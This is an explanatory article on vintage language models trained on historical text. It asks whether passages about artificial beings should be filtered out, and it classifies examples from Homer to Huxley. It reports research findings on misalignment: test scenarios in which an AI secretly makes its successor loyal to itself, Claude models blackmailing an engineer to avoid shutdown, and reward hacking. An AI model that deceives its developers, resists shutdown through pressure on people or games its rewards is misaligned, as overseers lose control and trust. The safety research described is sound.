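# Filtering automata and artificial beings out of historical text used to train language models

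## What are old-text language models, and why remove artificial beings from them?

Researchers use the term vintage models for language models trained only on text written before a chosen date, often before the computer was invented. The training text includes old books, newspapers, scientific journals and court reports, some of which describe artificial beings such as clay servants that come to life, statues that think, automata that play chess and machines that evolve. To build a model with no concept of an artificial agent, a designer would have to find and remove those passages. A designer might want such a model because some AI safety researchers suspect that models learn bad behavior from what people have written about machines.

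A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It first learns to do this in pretraining, using a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. At each position in the corpus, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually appears there. The penalty for each prediction is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token, so it is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and three bits for 1/8. This procedure only trains the model to imitate text, as Owain Evans points out in *Vintage Large Language Models*, and does not reward truth. A later stage, post-training, trains the model to answer questions.

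The term "vintage" comes from Evans, and several teams have since built the kind of model he described. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters and a corpus of 260 billion tokens of English. Its cutoff date, after which no text should enter the corpus, is the end of 1930, because works up to then are in the public domain in the United States. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, 54 billion tokens and a cutoff of 1913. Almost 98 percent of its text comes from one collection of digitised books from Harvard Library. A group of economic historians built Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters each, 80 billion tokens of training text and cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. For other languages, *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) presents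 much smaller models trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does something similar for Classical Chinese.

Levine and colleagues also announced a larger successor, on the level of OpenAI's GPT-3, for the summer of 2026, but it does not seem to have been released. In June, the project's talkie-lm collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face held only models of 13 billion parameters, and in mid-September they still listed the successor on their page as a model they hoped to release "this summer".

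All of these models are weak by current standards. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Luo and colleagues measured 55.8 percent for talkie, 43.3 percent for TypewriterLM and 77.4 percent for Qwen3-4B, a modern model smaller than either. Some of the gap comes from optical character recognition (OCR), the machine transcription of scans used to turn old printed pages into training text. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on conventional OCR text reaches only 30 percent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raises the figure to about 70 percent.

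### What the makers want

People who build old-text language models mostly want to study how well a model can predict events that its training text doesn't cover. A modern model asked to forecast the First World War has already been trained on accounts of how it went, a problem that Luo and colleagues discuss as lookahead bias. A model trained only on text up to 1913 avoids this problem. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and computed how many bits per byte talkie needed to encode each one. The figure rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

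Vintage models are also useful for tests whose questions must not appear in the training data. If exam questions slip into a modern corpus, the model's score on them means little, but genuine text from 1930 cannot contain Python exercises. The vintage models solved some Python problems when given a few worked examples in the prompt and a hundred attempts at each problem, but every correct answer was a one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. Evans is also interested in invention (could a model whose training text stops at 1600 arrive at Newton's laws?) and in the historical interest of conversing with another century.

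Removing artificial beings serves none of these purposes and would undermine some of them. A historian who wants to know what readers in 1913 thought of machinery needs the strange machines left in. Levine and colleagues imagine that a vintage model might reach later ideas by itself, including those in Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. Cutting every earlier thinking machine from the corpus would change what that test measures.

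Two existing aims come close. According to Highload's *Вінтажний чат-бот*, a Ukrainian news report, Duvenaud hopes to learn how language models form a picture of themselves, and he values talkie partly because it lacks any concept of a language model. Evans suggests training on combinations of Western and Chinese texts that no single library ever held, to see what intellectual history might have followed. A corpus in which nobody had ever imagined an artificial mind would be the same kind of counterfactual, made by removing text.

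### The argument from characters

The safety case for the subtraction runs roughly as follows.

1. Pretraining makes a model continue text as the writer of that text would have continued it.

2. Text comes from somebody. To continue it well, the model has to write as a particular character, whether a bishop, a bankrupt or a ship's surgeon. The usual term for this character is a persona.

3. The personas a model can write as depend on its corpus.

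4. When a developer tells a model that it is an artificial assistant, the closest personas are the artificial agents in the corpus. Many of those have aims of their own, and deceive or destroy the people who made them.

5. A corpus without artificial agents offers no such persona to fall into.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed an early version of this worry in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They treat a language model as a predictor of the text the world will produce. Once AI systems write a large share of that text, an accurate predictor may predict what an AI would write, and that AI may be malign.

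A related idea, self-fulfilling misalignment, emphasizes the descriptions rather than the authors. "Misalignment" here means that a system acts against its makers' intentions. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, a post that credits the safety researcher Alex Turner's discussion of the effect, gives the popular form of the hypothesis, which is that AIs turn bad by reading everything people have written about AIs turning bad.

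There is decent evidence that personas affect how a model behaves. Earlier experiments showed that training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in many unrelated ones. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) traces this to a feature inside the model that corresponds to a misaligned persona. Evans also guesses that "most sophisticated model agency operates through personas", according to Qureshi's summary of an interview with him.

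The step from there to filtering is weaker. OpenAI describes personas as types of people, some of them careless or misleading, and a historical corpus is full of such people, along with mutinous servants, poisoners and fallen angels. If a model with no concept of an artificial agent is told that it is a machine that answers letters, it still has to write as some character, and nothing in the argument determines which. It could write as a loyal clerk, an oracle or a resentful slave. Qureshi's summary includes a further warning that models can combine individually harmless training examples with what they know from pretraining and infer a much broader character.

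The argument supports the claim that filtering would remove one ready-made bad character, but not that the model would be safe. Experiments can test whether descriptions of AI in a pretraining corpus shift a model's behaviour, and researchers have run one on modern text. A filtered vintage model would allow a more extreme test than modern web text does, because discussion of AI is everywhere on the modern web.

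### Why a cutoff date is not enough

An early cutoff date solves much of the problem by excluding almost everything written about AI under that name. It also nearly eliminates the concern about predicting AI authors, because no AI was writing prose in 1930.

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is about a man who assembles a living creature that turns on him. Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) has chapters on machines that evolve and may come to rule their makers. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920, English translation 1923) introduced the word "robot" and ends with the artificial workers killing off mankind. All three predate talkie's cutoff, but TypewriterLM's 1913 cutoff excludes *R.U.R.*

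A designer could move the cutoff date back to 1817, but that would discard most of TypewriterLM's already small corpus, which dates mostly from between 1800 and 1900. It also would not remove all artificial beings, because the golem and the bronze giants of Greek myth are far older than Shelley.

Another, more ordinary problem with dates is temporal leakage, in which later material slips into a corpus meant to stop at a cutoff date. Some of it comes from wrong catalogue entries, and some is inside correctly dated books. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930* gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface in its 1960 edition. Levine and colleagues ran a classifier over their corpus to catch anachronisms, but talkie still picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Evans thinks that zero leakage is impossible even in principle,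 because what later generations chose to keep depends on what they cared about.

Kocur's audit of the Polish corpus shows that date fields can miss later text. He checked 3,978 documents against the Internet Archive's records and found 13 scans from its lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright. The date field had flagged none of them. Translations were a bigger problem because the library that supplied his literary texts files them by the period of the original work, so volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s had passed as older text. Kocur estimates that later material from this library still makes up between 0.04 and 0.38 percent of the corpus.

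Leakage and artificial beings are different faults, and a tool for finding one will not find the other. Leaked text, such as a modern preface, is too new for the corpus, but *Erewhon* dates from the right period, so even a perfect anachronism filter will keep it. Both faults probably occur in the same volumes, though, because books that later readers prize for foreseeing robots are good candidates for a modern introduction, which will very likely mention robots.

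Post-training can also introduce ideas that the filter was meant to keep out. Levine and colleagues avoided ready-made chat data, partly because it would bring modern expectations of what an assistant is like, and drew their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar works. But they then used two modern models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 as its partner in practice conversations. They concede that this shapes talkie anachronistically, and a smaller version spoke in listicles after the process. If a model can pick up listicles from a modern assistant, it might also pick up the assistant's persona, which would defeat the purpose of filtering the corpus.

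Luo and colleagues are stricter. They accept a training answer only if every word in it appears in the pre-1913 source passage or in a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Even so, Claude Opus wrote the questions for their core set of 1,000 examples, which human reviewers then checked for later knowledge.

### Precision, recall and base rate

A target passage is one that presents a made thing as acting for itself. Any method for removing such passages will miss some and remove harmless ones by mistake, and three quantities describe how well it does. In an invented example, a sample holds 100 passages, of which 5 are targets. A filter removes 8 passages, of which 4 are targets and 4 are harmless, such as one where a novelist calls a dull clerk an automaton.

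- The base rate is the share of all passages that are targets: 5 in 100, or 5 percent.

- Precision is the share of removed passages that really were targets: 4 in 8, or 50 percent.

- Recall is the share of all targets that the filter removed: 4 in 5, or 80 percent.

The four harmless passages that the filter removed are collateral removal. The one target left in the text is part of the residue, which is whatever still conveys the idea of an artificial agent after filtering.

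Precision depends heavily on the base rate, and this is easy to overlook. Write $b$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the share of harmless passages that the filter removes by mistake, which in the example is 4 in 95, or about 4.2 percent. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

If the same filter, with the same $r$ and $f$, is run on a corpus of 100,000 passages in which only one in a thousand is a target, it removes 80 of the 100 targets and about 4,200 harmless passages. Its precision drops from 50 percent to under 2 percent. Artificial beings are presumably rare in most old print, so a trial on a sample rich in them will show much higher precision than the filter would have on a whole library.

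High recall is hard because famous works survive in many editions. Kocur notes that a clean transcription and a bad scan of the same book share so little exact wording that his software for finding duplicates does not match them. A designer who has removed one copy of *Frankenstein* therefore cannot assume that the others have been removed too.

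## Does text about artificial agents change how a model behaves?

Text about AI does change how a model trained on modern text behaves, at least on one kind of test. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch and varied only the material about AI. Removing that material made the models choose harmful actions less often on a multiple-choice test, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced harmful choices much more. Other teams have since found that such effects often fade on more realistic tests. Nobody seems to have tried the experiment on historical text.

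### The experiment

The models had 6.9 billion parameters each. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents in a final stage called midtraining. The team trained four main versions:

- one on the full corpus;

- one on a filtered corpus, from which a keyword list had removed most discussion of AI (the team filled the gap with repeats of documents that had passed the filter);

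- one on the full corpus plus about 1 percent of machine-written documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and does the wrong thing;

- one on the full corpus plus about 1 percent of similar documents in which the AI does the right thing.

They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model has to design its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The harmful action would always help a system with its own aims, for example by keeping it running. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the scenarios from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the added documents describe similar situations. It wrote the other 1,503 from a textbook, and the team made no matching documents for them, to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents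 didn't cover.

The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model chose the harmful action. Random guessing would give 50. The last two columns show results after post-training, which was identical for all the models, with a prompt that began "You are an AI assistant".

| Training text | Articles, before | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 45 | 40 | 41 | 39 |
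| AI text removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 26 |
| Bad-AI documents added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Good-AI documents added | 9 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| AI text removed, good-AI documents added | 4 | 4 | 11 | 9 |

Most of the benefit of filtering remained after post-training. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models shrank from 14 points to 10 on the article scenarios and from 18 to 13 on the textbook ones.

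The third row weakens the case for removing stories about bad machines, because after post-training, the model with extra documents about bad AIs did better than the model with almost no text about AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Timing also matters. When they added the bad documents only in midtraining, the harm persisted, at 47 percent on the article scenarios.

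Some findings also changed between versions of the study. An earlier draft of *Alignment Pretraining*, posted on the forum LessWrong, reported that after further training on harmless quiz and programming questions, some models returned to the misalignment rates they had before post-training. The later version used about six times as much of this training and found no such reversal.

### What the keyword list removed

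Some terms on the keyword list were enough to remove a document by themselves. These included names from science fiction such as Skynet, the names of AI companies and safety organisations, and general terms such as "LLM" and "transformer". The filter also removed any document that contained, anywhere in its text, both a term for an intelligent non-human entity (the list had 128 of these, including "AI", "robot" and "autonomous system") and a word with a bad or ominous sense, such as "kills", "evil", "goals" or "extinction".

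Tice and colleagues designed the list to catch all 230 documents that they had labelled as describing misaligned AI or conflict between humans and other intelligent beings, while removing less than 10 percent of the corpus. It flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data and 7.88 percent of the midtraining data. Much of the flagged text was ordinary writing about science, software, ecology and military matters. One removed document, a news story about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI, mentions a robot that looks for land mines.

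Removing the text did little harm to the models' capabilities. The filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven capability tests after post-training, compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered one. *Deep Ignorance*, the EleutherAI project that supplied the unfiltered pretraining checkpoint, had similarly found that removing about a tenth of the data with a blocklist had little effect on unrelated knowledge.

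Several of these terms would match unrelated text from before 1900. The matching ignores capital letters, so "MIRI", the acronym of a safety organisation, would match "miri", a form of the Latin word for "wonderful". Electrical engineers were writing about transformers in the 1880s. English travellers used "robot" for the labour that Hungarian peasants owed their landlords, decades before Čapek's play gave it the modern sense. "Ai" is a three-toed sloth and a city that Joshua's army destroys. A complete King James Bible contains both "Ai" and "evil", so the filter would delete all of it if the corpus stored it as one document.

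None of the example terms in the paper would match text about a golem, a bronze giant or a chess-playing automaton. The full list is longer, but it was designed to find modern discussion of AI, and anyone filtering historical text would need to write a new one.

### What the drop from 45 to 31 means

The filtered model's results don't by themselves show that stories about evil machines make models worse, because the filter also removed technical papers, company news and stories about friendly robots. Adding stories about bad AIs is a more direct test. It raised the rate of harmful choices by 6 points on the article scenarios but did not raise it on the textbook ones.

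If the filtered model had just been guessing what an AI would do, its score would have moved towards 50 percent, but it moved away. A separate personality test gave the opposite result. Each question in that test has four answers, two of which express a trait such as Machiavellianism or psychopathy. The filtered model scored closer to chance than the unfiltered one, so it looked worse on these traits. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a poor understanding of how an "AI system" should behave. A model with no concept of an artificial agent might have this problem more severely.

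The best evidence for the argument from characters comes from a test in the appendix, in which the team also ran the scenarios after post-training without telling the models that they were AI assistants. Adding the sentence "You are an AI assistant" raised the unfiltered model's rate of harmful choices from 35 to 41 percent on the article scenarios and from 29 to 39 percent on the textbook scenarios. The filtered model's rate changed by about one point or less. This would be expected if the label "AI" evokes a character that the model learned from its corpus. The comparison is imperfect because a scenario about designing a "successor model" already implies that the reader is a machine, but the pattern is hard to explain if the filter only changed the model's general quality.

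There are reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. Each training run cost about $35,000, and the team couldn't afford to repeat runs with different random seeds. Their error bars therefore cover changes in the wording of the prompt, but not random variation between training runs. Also, OLMo-3 7B, an open model of similar size from another group, chose the harmful action in only 14 percent of the article scenarios when told that it was an AI assistant, so other differences in training can evidently matter more than this filter.

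Filtering also gave no protection against later training on narrow bad examples. All four models became broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations.

### Other tests in 2026

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is the closest to a replication of Tice's study. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice's good-AI documents, trained another on the same amount of bad-AI documents, and gave a third neither. All three then went through reasoning training with no safety component. On Tice's multiple-choice scenarios, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in Tice's study. In chat tests, the good and bad documents mostly had similar effects, and the model trained on bad documents did better on one test of concern for human well-being.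 In tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. The experiment did not include a filtered model, so it tested the effect of adding text rather than removing it.

Chen (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, removed post-training examples that a forecasting method had flagged as likely to cause misalignment. Here too, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

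Anthropic's results give more support to the idea that stories matter. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied scenarios in which earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and draws on expectations about fictional AIs that it "most likely" learned from science fiction. Training on 14 million tokens of new stories about AIs with good values reduced the bad behaviour. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's principles cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

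Anthropic's public summary was less cautious. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude's 'Blackmail' Behavior to Online AI Narratives* quotes a post in which Anthropic says the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...". Kutasov and colleagues' experiments added good stories but didn't remove bad ones. Adding good stories could help even if bad ones didn't cause the behavior, so the claim that science fiction caused it remains a plausible guess.

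Critics argue that post-training matters more than anything in the pretraining corpus. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written before Tice's study, points out that Claude doesn't generally behave like the Terminator, even though its training text is full of such characters. It also cites an earlier Anthropic experiment in which fake documents about a cheating Claude made the model cheat more, but fairly simple post-training removed most of the effect.

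*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) now provides stronger evidence on this side. Baines, Bostock and colleagues trained models on 190 million tokens about a fictional shipping charter that puts fair rules above profit. They then gave the models 8,192 examples of assigning ships in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the charter and profit later favoured different choices, the largest model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13 percent, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

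This result should worry the maker of a filtered old-text model more than it reassures them. If 164 examples can outweigh 190 million tokens, then a few examples written by a modern assistant may shape the model's character more than all the golems and other artificial beings in the old text. The risk is real, because Luo and colleagues report that the makers of GPT-1900, another historical model, tuned it on answers that a modern language model had written freely.

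One finding favours removal. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, added documents that described reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating at the task) as acceptable, hoping that a model that later learned to cheat wouldn't become bad in other ways. The models' outputs described reward hacking favourably, but the models still became broadly misaligned. The added documents could predictably create new associations but did not reliably override old ones. If that is right, it may be easier to keep a bad association out of a model than to correct it afterwards.

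### What carries over to old text

Probably not much of the measured effect carries over directly to historical text, most obviously because the quantities differ. Tice and colleagues' bad-AI documents made up about 1 percent of the training text and had only a small effect before post-training. One percent of TypewriterLM's corpus would be 540 million tokens, or roughly five thousand novels the length of *Frankenstein*. Old passages about artificial beings almost certainly make up far less than that, and most contain little about how the being makes decisions.

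Tice and colleagues also found that long fiction works poorly. They rewrote public-domain stories to include a kind and dependable AI (one gives Huckleberry Finn an AI companion) and added about 880 million tokens of the results in midtraining. This raised the scores much less than documents that described an AI's decisions directly. They suggest this is because most of a novel is plot and scenery. Novels with a bad creature in them may have a similarly weak effect. However, Kutasov and colleagues did get good results from stories, using more capable models and different tests.

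The label "AI" seems to account for much of the effect in the modern experiment, but it has no such meaning in a corpus that stops in 1913. The artificial beings in that corpus are made of clay, clockwork, bronze or stitched flesh. A story about one of them would affect a model addressed as a "calculating engine" or an "artificial correspondent" only if the model connected the two as things that people have made. None of these experiments measured whether a model generalises from a creature of flesh to a machine.

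Still, the few artificial beings in old text could influence a model out of proportion to their number. A modern corpus contains many descriptions of ordinary, useful software, which dilute the stories about killer robots. An old corpus has no such descriptions, so if a user tells a model trained on it that it is a made thing with a mind, golems and other artificial creatures may be the only examples of that kind in its training data. This seems to be the best argument for filtering old text, but it is a conjecture. The multiple-choice scenarios that Tice and colleagues used couldn't test it on a model whose training text ends in 1913, because they refer to successor models and training.

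### Adding good examples instead

For someone who just wants a better-behaved model, Tice and colleagues' results favour adding good examples over filtering. Adding examples cut the rate of harmful choices from 45 to 9 percent, while filtering cut it to 31 percent. Doing both cut it to 4 percent, but after post-training the difference between doing both and only adding examples was just a point or two. They conclude that the gain isn't worth the trouble of filtering at scale. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also provides some support for adding examples. It found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values depending on the documents they trained on beforehand.

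The comparison makes adding documents look somewhat more effective than it is because, as one commenter on the LessWrong draft pointed out, the added documents closely resemble the test scenarios. The results on the textbook scenarios partly address this objection, since those scenarios had no matching documents and the rate still fell to 6 percent. But they cover the same general subject in the same two-choice format, and OpenAI's chat and agent tests, which differ more, showed no such advantage.

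In the same discussion, a member of the team said that they did not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI, partly because it would make models worse at reasoning about AI risk. That matters little for a model trained on text up to 1913. But with old text as well as modern, a model that has never seen discussion of how an artificial agent might go wrong has less to draw on when judging its own actions. Tice and colleagues' good documents often show an AI considering the harmful action and deciding against it, and the filtered model had rarely if ever seen such examples.

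None of this helps a designer who wants a model with no concept of an artificial agent, because those good documents are all about artificial agents and would teach the model the concept. The designer could add text about good people instead, but old books already contain plenty of it.

Another option is to add a good character without saying what it is. Tice and colleagues tried something close to this on filtered text. They wrote 28,872 stories about a virtuous entity known only by a special token, a made-up symbol with no prior meaning, and told the model that it was that entity. The model chose harmful actions less often than a model trained on unfiltered text, but the method worked less well than documents about AI.

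In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters. They inserted short first-person reflections into about 10 percent of the pretraining documents, each judging the text so far by a written set of values, and then used post-training to associate this voice with the assistant. The resulting models followed the values better and were harder to trick into giving harmful help than a model trained with the harmful documents removed. That filter targeted harmful text in general, not text about AI. The benefit shrank when the post-training conversations didn't match the voice.

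In principle, the reflections in an old-text corpus could come from a narrator who never mentions being made. A modern model would presumably have to write them, which risks anachronism, and they would have to avoid the idea of an artificial agent as strictly as the rest of the corpus does. The model trained on the corpus would then have a decent character to write as. But a user would eventually tell that character that it is a machine, and these experiments don't show how it would respond.

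## What counts as an artificial being in old text?

A filter needs a rule for telling target passages from harmless ones. The rough definition, a passage that presents a made thing as acting for itself, is enough for *Frankenstein* but leaves many cases open. Does a steam engine act for itself? Does a philosopher who imagines a thinking machine in order to rule it out count as presenting one? And what about a writer who calls a servant a machine? Four criteria make the definition more exact:

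1. Somebody made the thing; it was not born.

2. It moves or acts of itself.

3. The writer credits it with aims or understanding.

4. The writer means this literally.

A strict rule removes a passage only if the thing it describes meets all four criteria. A broad rule requires only the first two, so it also removes passages about mindless automata and imaginary machines, as well as some figures of speech.

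Applying the criteria requires a few conventions. First, a god counts as a maker when he works as a craftsman, but not when he creates natural kinds. Otherwise Adam, whom God forms from dust in Genesis, would be an artificial being, and so would everyone whose body a philosopher describes as God's handiwork. Second, the manner of making doesn't matter. Čapek's robots count, even though Riskin (2016) points out in *Frolicsome Engines* that they are closer to clones than to machines because their makers grow them in vats.

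The second criterion is very old. The word "automaton" comes from Greek roots meaning "self-moving", and Riskin links it to Aristotle's view that living things are those that move themselves at will. But ordinary machinery can meet this criterion too. A clock runs for days without anyone touching it, and Victorian cotton mills were full of spinning machines called self-acting mules. The broad rule has to require that the writer draw attention to the thing acting by itself, because otherwise it would delete most books on engineering. Two careful readers will sometimes apply this loose standard differently.

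For the fourth criterion, a claim in fiction counts as literal if it is true within the story. A prediction counts as a claim, but a supposition ("if a machine could...") does not. The broad rule has no fourth criterion, so it accepts suppositions. A passage that only denies that a made thing can act fails both rules.

### Made things with minds

In book 18 of the *Iliad*, Hephaestus, the smith of the gods, has golden handmaids who, in Samuel Butler's 1898 translation, are like real young women, "with sense and reason, voice also and strength". They meet all four criteria, although the reader has to infer from the gold that someone made them. In Theodore Buckley's translation, they have "prudence with understanding" instead of sense and reason. An English corpus may contain several such versions of the same passage.

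When Thetis arrives, Hephaestus is finishing twenty tripods with golden wheels, which will travel to the gods' assemblies and back by themselves. Homer does not say they have any understanding, so the broad rule covers them but the strict one does not.

Frankenstein's creature is an easier case. In Shelley's novel, after Frankenstein destroys the female companion he had promised to make, the creature calls him a slave and tells him, "You are my creator, but I am your master; obey!" The creature is made of flesh, but none of the criteria depends on the material.

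"The Book of the Machines" is harder to classify because it is satire. It is part of *Erewhon* (1872), a novel by Samuel Butler, who later translated Homer. The narrator visits a country whose people destroyed their advanced machines, and he translates the treatise that persuaded them to do it. According to the treatise, machines will one day "rule us with a rod of iron", but they will probably treat people kindly, as people treat domestic animals, because they will need human servants to feed them, nurse them when they are sick and help bring up their young. Its fictional writer expects little resistance, because most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price. He thinks the revolution is perhaps ten thousand years away.

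Some reviewers took the chapters for a joke at Darwin's expense, but Butler denied this in a later preface. Within the story, the writer of the treatise means what he writes, and his readers smashed their machines because of it, so by the convention for fiction the passage is a target under the strict rule. If the fourth criterion referred to Butler's own beliefs, the passage could fail to count as a target. That would be a bad result, because the passage is probably the closest match in a Victorian corpus to modern writing about losing control of AI. The machines' "young" fit the first criterion less clearly, but they count as made because people still have to help produce them.

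### Imagined machines and iron slaves

The next three passages are targets under the broad rule only.

In *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle calls a slave "an animated instrument". He then says that if every tool could do its work on command, or by anticipating its master's wishes, like the legendary moving statues of Daedalus or Homer's tripods, "the shuttle would then weave, and the lyre play of itself", and masters would not need slaves. His argument depends on real shuttles being unable to do this, so the passage fails the fourth criterion. But the imagined shuttle meets the other three, because a tool that anticipates a wish has some kind of understanding. Someone who had never thought of an intelligent tool could get the idea from this passage.

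In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), extracted in *Descartes's Method for Certainty of Knowledge*, Descartes says that nobody could distinguish a machine with the organs and shape of an ape from a real ape. But he proposes two tests for telling people from machines "bearing the image of our bodies" and imitating human actions. First, such machines could never arrange words to answer whatever someone said to them. Second, however well they did some things, they would fail at others, which would reveal that they acted from the arrangement of their parts and without knowledge.

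Descartes supposes a machine that acts like a person, which is enough to meet the broad rule. He then denies that it understands anything, so it fails the third and fourth criteria. The passage is hard to filter because Descartes describes the artificial person in some detail before rejecting it. He argues against artificial minds, but he also says that one would have to hold a conversation.

In the third passage, a character speaks of a machine as a person. Smith, in *Voltaire in the Crystal Palace* (1851), imagines the ghost of Voltaire taking a train to London to see the Great Exhibition, the international show of industry held that year. A professor of mechanics shows him a locomotive and calls it "one of our iron slaves; we feed him upon coal". The locomotive is a made thing, and the professor presents it as going by itself, but "slaves" is a figure of speech, since nobody in the conversation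 believes that the locomotive understands an order.

Voltaire disputes even the claim that the engine goes by itself. He has seen one man grease its wheels, another trim its lamps, and a third stand beside the line with his arm out as a living signal post. He replies that the iron slave needs many other slaves who are not made of iron. A melancholy Englishman then complains that people are making machines that enslave them. In a modern text, that complaint would probably be about AI taking over, but the Englishman is worried about drudgery and social degradation, and wants people to give up luxuries they don't need.

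### Denials, and people called machines

Psalm 115 mocks the idols of other nations, which men made from silver and gold. In the King James Bible of 1611, "They have mouths, but they speak not", and their eyes, ears, noses, hands and feet are just as useless. The idols meet the first criterion but not the second, so neither rule removes the passage.

Edgar Allan Poe gives a more elaborate denial in *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (Southern Literary Messenger, April 1836), arguing that a man was hidden inside the Turk, a life-sized figure that appeared to play chess. Wolfgang von Kempelen built the Turk in 1769, and showmen exhibited it in Europe and America until a fire destroyed it in 1854. Poe lists observations from repeated visits to the show, and one of them is close to an experiment. About two seconds before the Turk's arm moved, he could see a slight motion under the drapery of its left shoulder.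 If the opponent took back his move in that interval, the arm stayed still, even though the exhibitor, Johann Maelzel, had his back turned. Poe concludes that somebody who could see the board was controlling the figure, and that its movements "are regulated by mind".

So the Turk doesn't act by itself, and Poe's passage fails both rules for the same reason as the psalm. Poe did think some machines were more capable than others. *Poe Exposes Maelzel's Automated Chess Player, Part II* (Ellison, 2017) quotes him denying any analogy between the Turk and Charles Babbage's calculating machine. According to Riskin, Poe accepted that a machine could calculate, because calculation follows a fixed course, but not that it could respond to an opponent's moves.

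In the last two passages, writers call living things machines. Thomas Henry Huxley's lecture of August 1874, *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, starts from Descartes's view that animals are machines without feeling. Huxley agrees that they are machines but thinks they are conscious. He argues that their consciousness has no more effect on what their bodies do than a steam whistle has on the engine that sounds it. He then extends the argument to people: "We are conscious automata". The Spectator reported that week that Huxley believed animals were "conscious machines".

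Huxley's machines are frogs, greyhounds and human beings, all of which were born, so the lecture fails the first criterion and therefore both rules. Out of context, that phrase looks like an ideal target because Huxley means it literally, he credits the machines with sensations and desires, and they move by themselves.

The last passage is a sentence from a nineteenth-century book in the British Library's digitised collection: "Our servants, like mere machines, move on their mercenary track without feeling." The servants have parents, so they also fail the first criterion. The machine in the comparison is a made thing, and a reader can picture it as an automaton moving by itself, which may be why trained annotators often disagree about such sentences. The subject of the sentence is the servants, so the passage does not count as describing an artificial being.

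This sentence reverses the comparison in the one about the iron slave. Here the writer compares people to machines to suggest that they have no inner life, while the other writer calls a machine a slave to suggest that it works willingly. Both rely on the similarity between a machine and a servant. Only the first criterion separates them, and applying it requires knowing whether each sentence is actually about people or a machine.

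### The verdicts

The table lists the verdicts. "Supposed" means the writer only imagines the thing having the property, and a dash marks a denial, where there is nothing to take literally.

| Passage | Date | Made | Acts of itself | Aims or understanding | Literal | Strict rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden handmaids | About 8th century BC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Remove | Remove |
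| Self-weaving shuttles | 4th century BC | Yes | Supposed | Supposed | No | Keep | Remove |
| Idols of Psalm 115 | King James Bible, 1611 | Yes | Denied | Denied | – | Keep | Keep |
| Machines in human form | 1637 | Yes | Supposed | Denied | No | Keep | Remove |
| Frankenstein's creature | 1818 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Remove | Remove |
| The chess-player | 1836 | Yes | Denied | Denied | – | Keep | Keep |
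| The Book of the Machines | 1872 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the story | Remove | Remove |
| Animals as automata | 1874 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep | Keep |
| Servants like machines | 19th century | No | Yes | Denied | No | Keep | Keep |
| Iron slaves | 1851 | Yes | Yes | Figurative | No | Keep | Remove |

The strict rule removes three of the ten passages and the broad rule removes six. If a designer labelled the passages by the strict rule, a filter that followed the broad rule perfectly would score 100 percent for recall but only 50 percent for precision. With labels based on the broad rule, the same filter would score 100 percent for both. Precision and recall therefore mean little unless the designer states the labelling rule.

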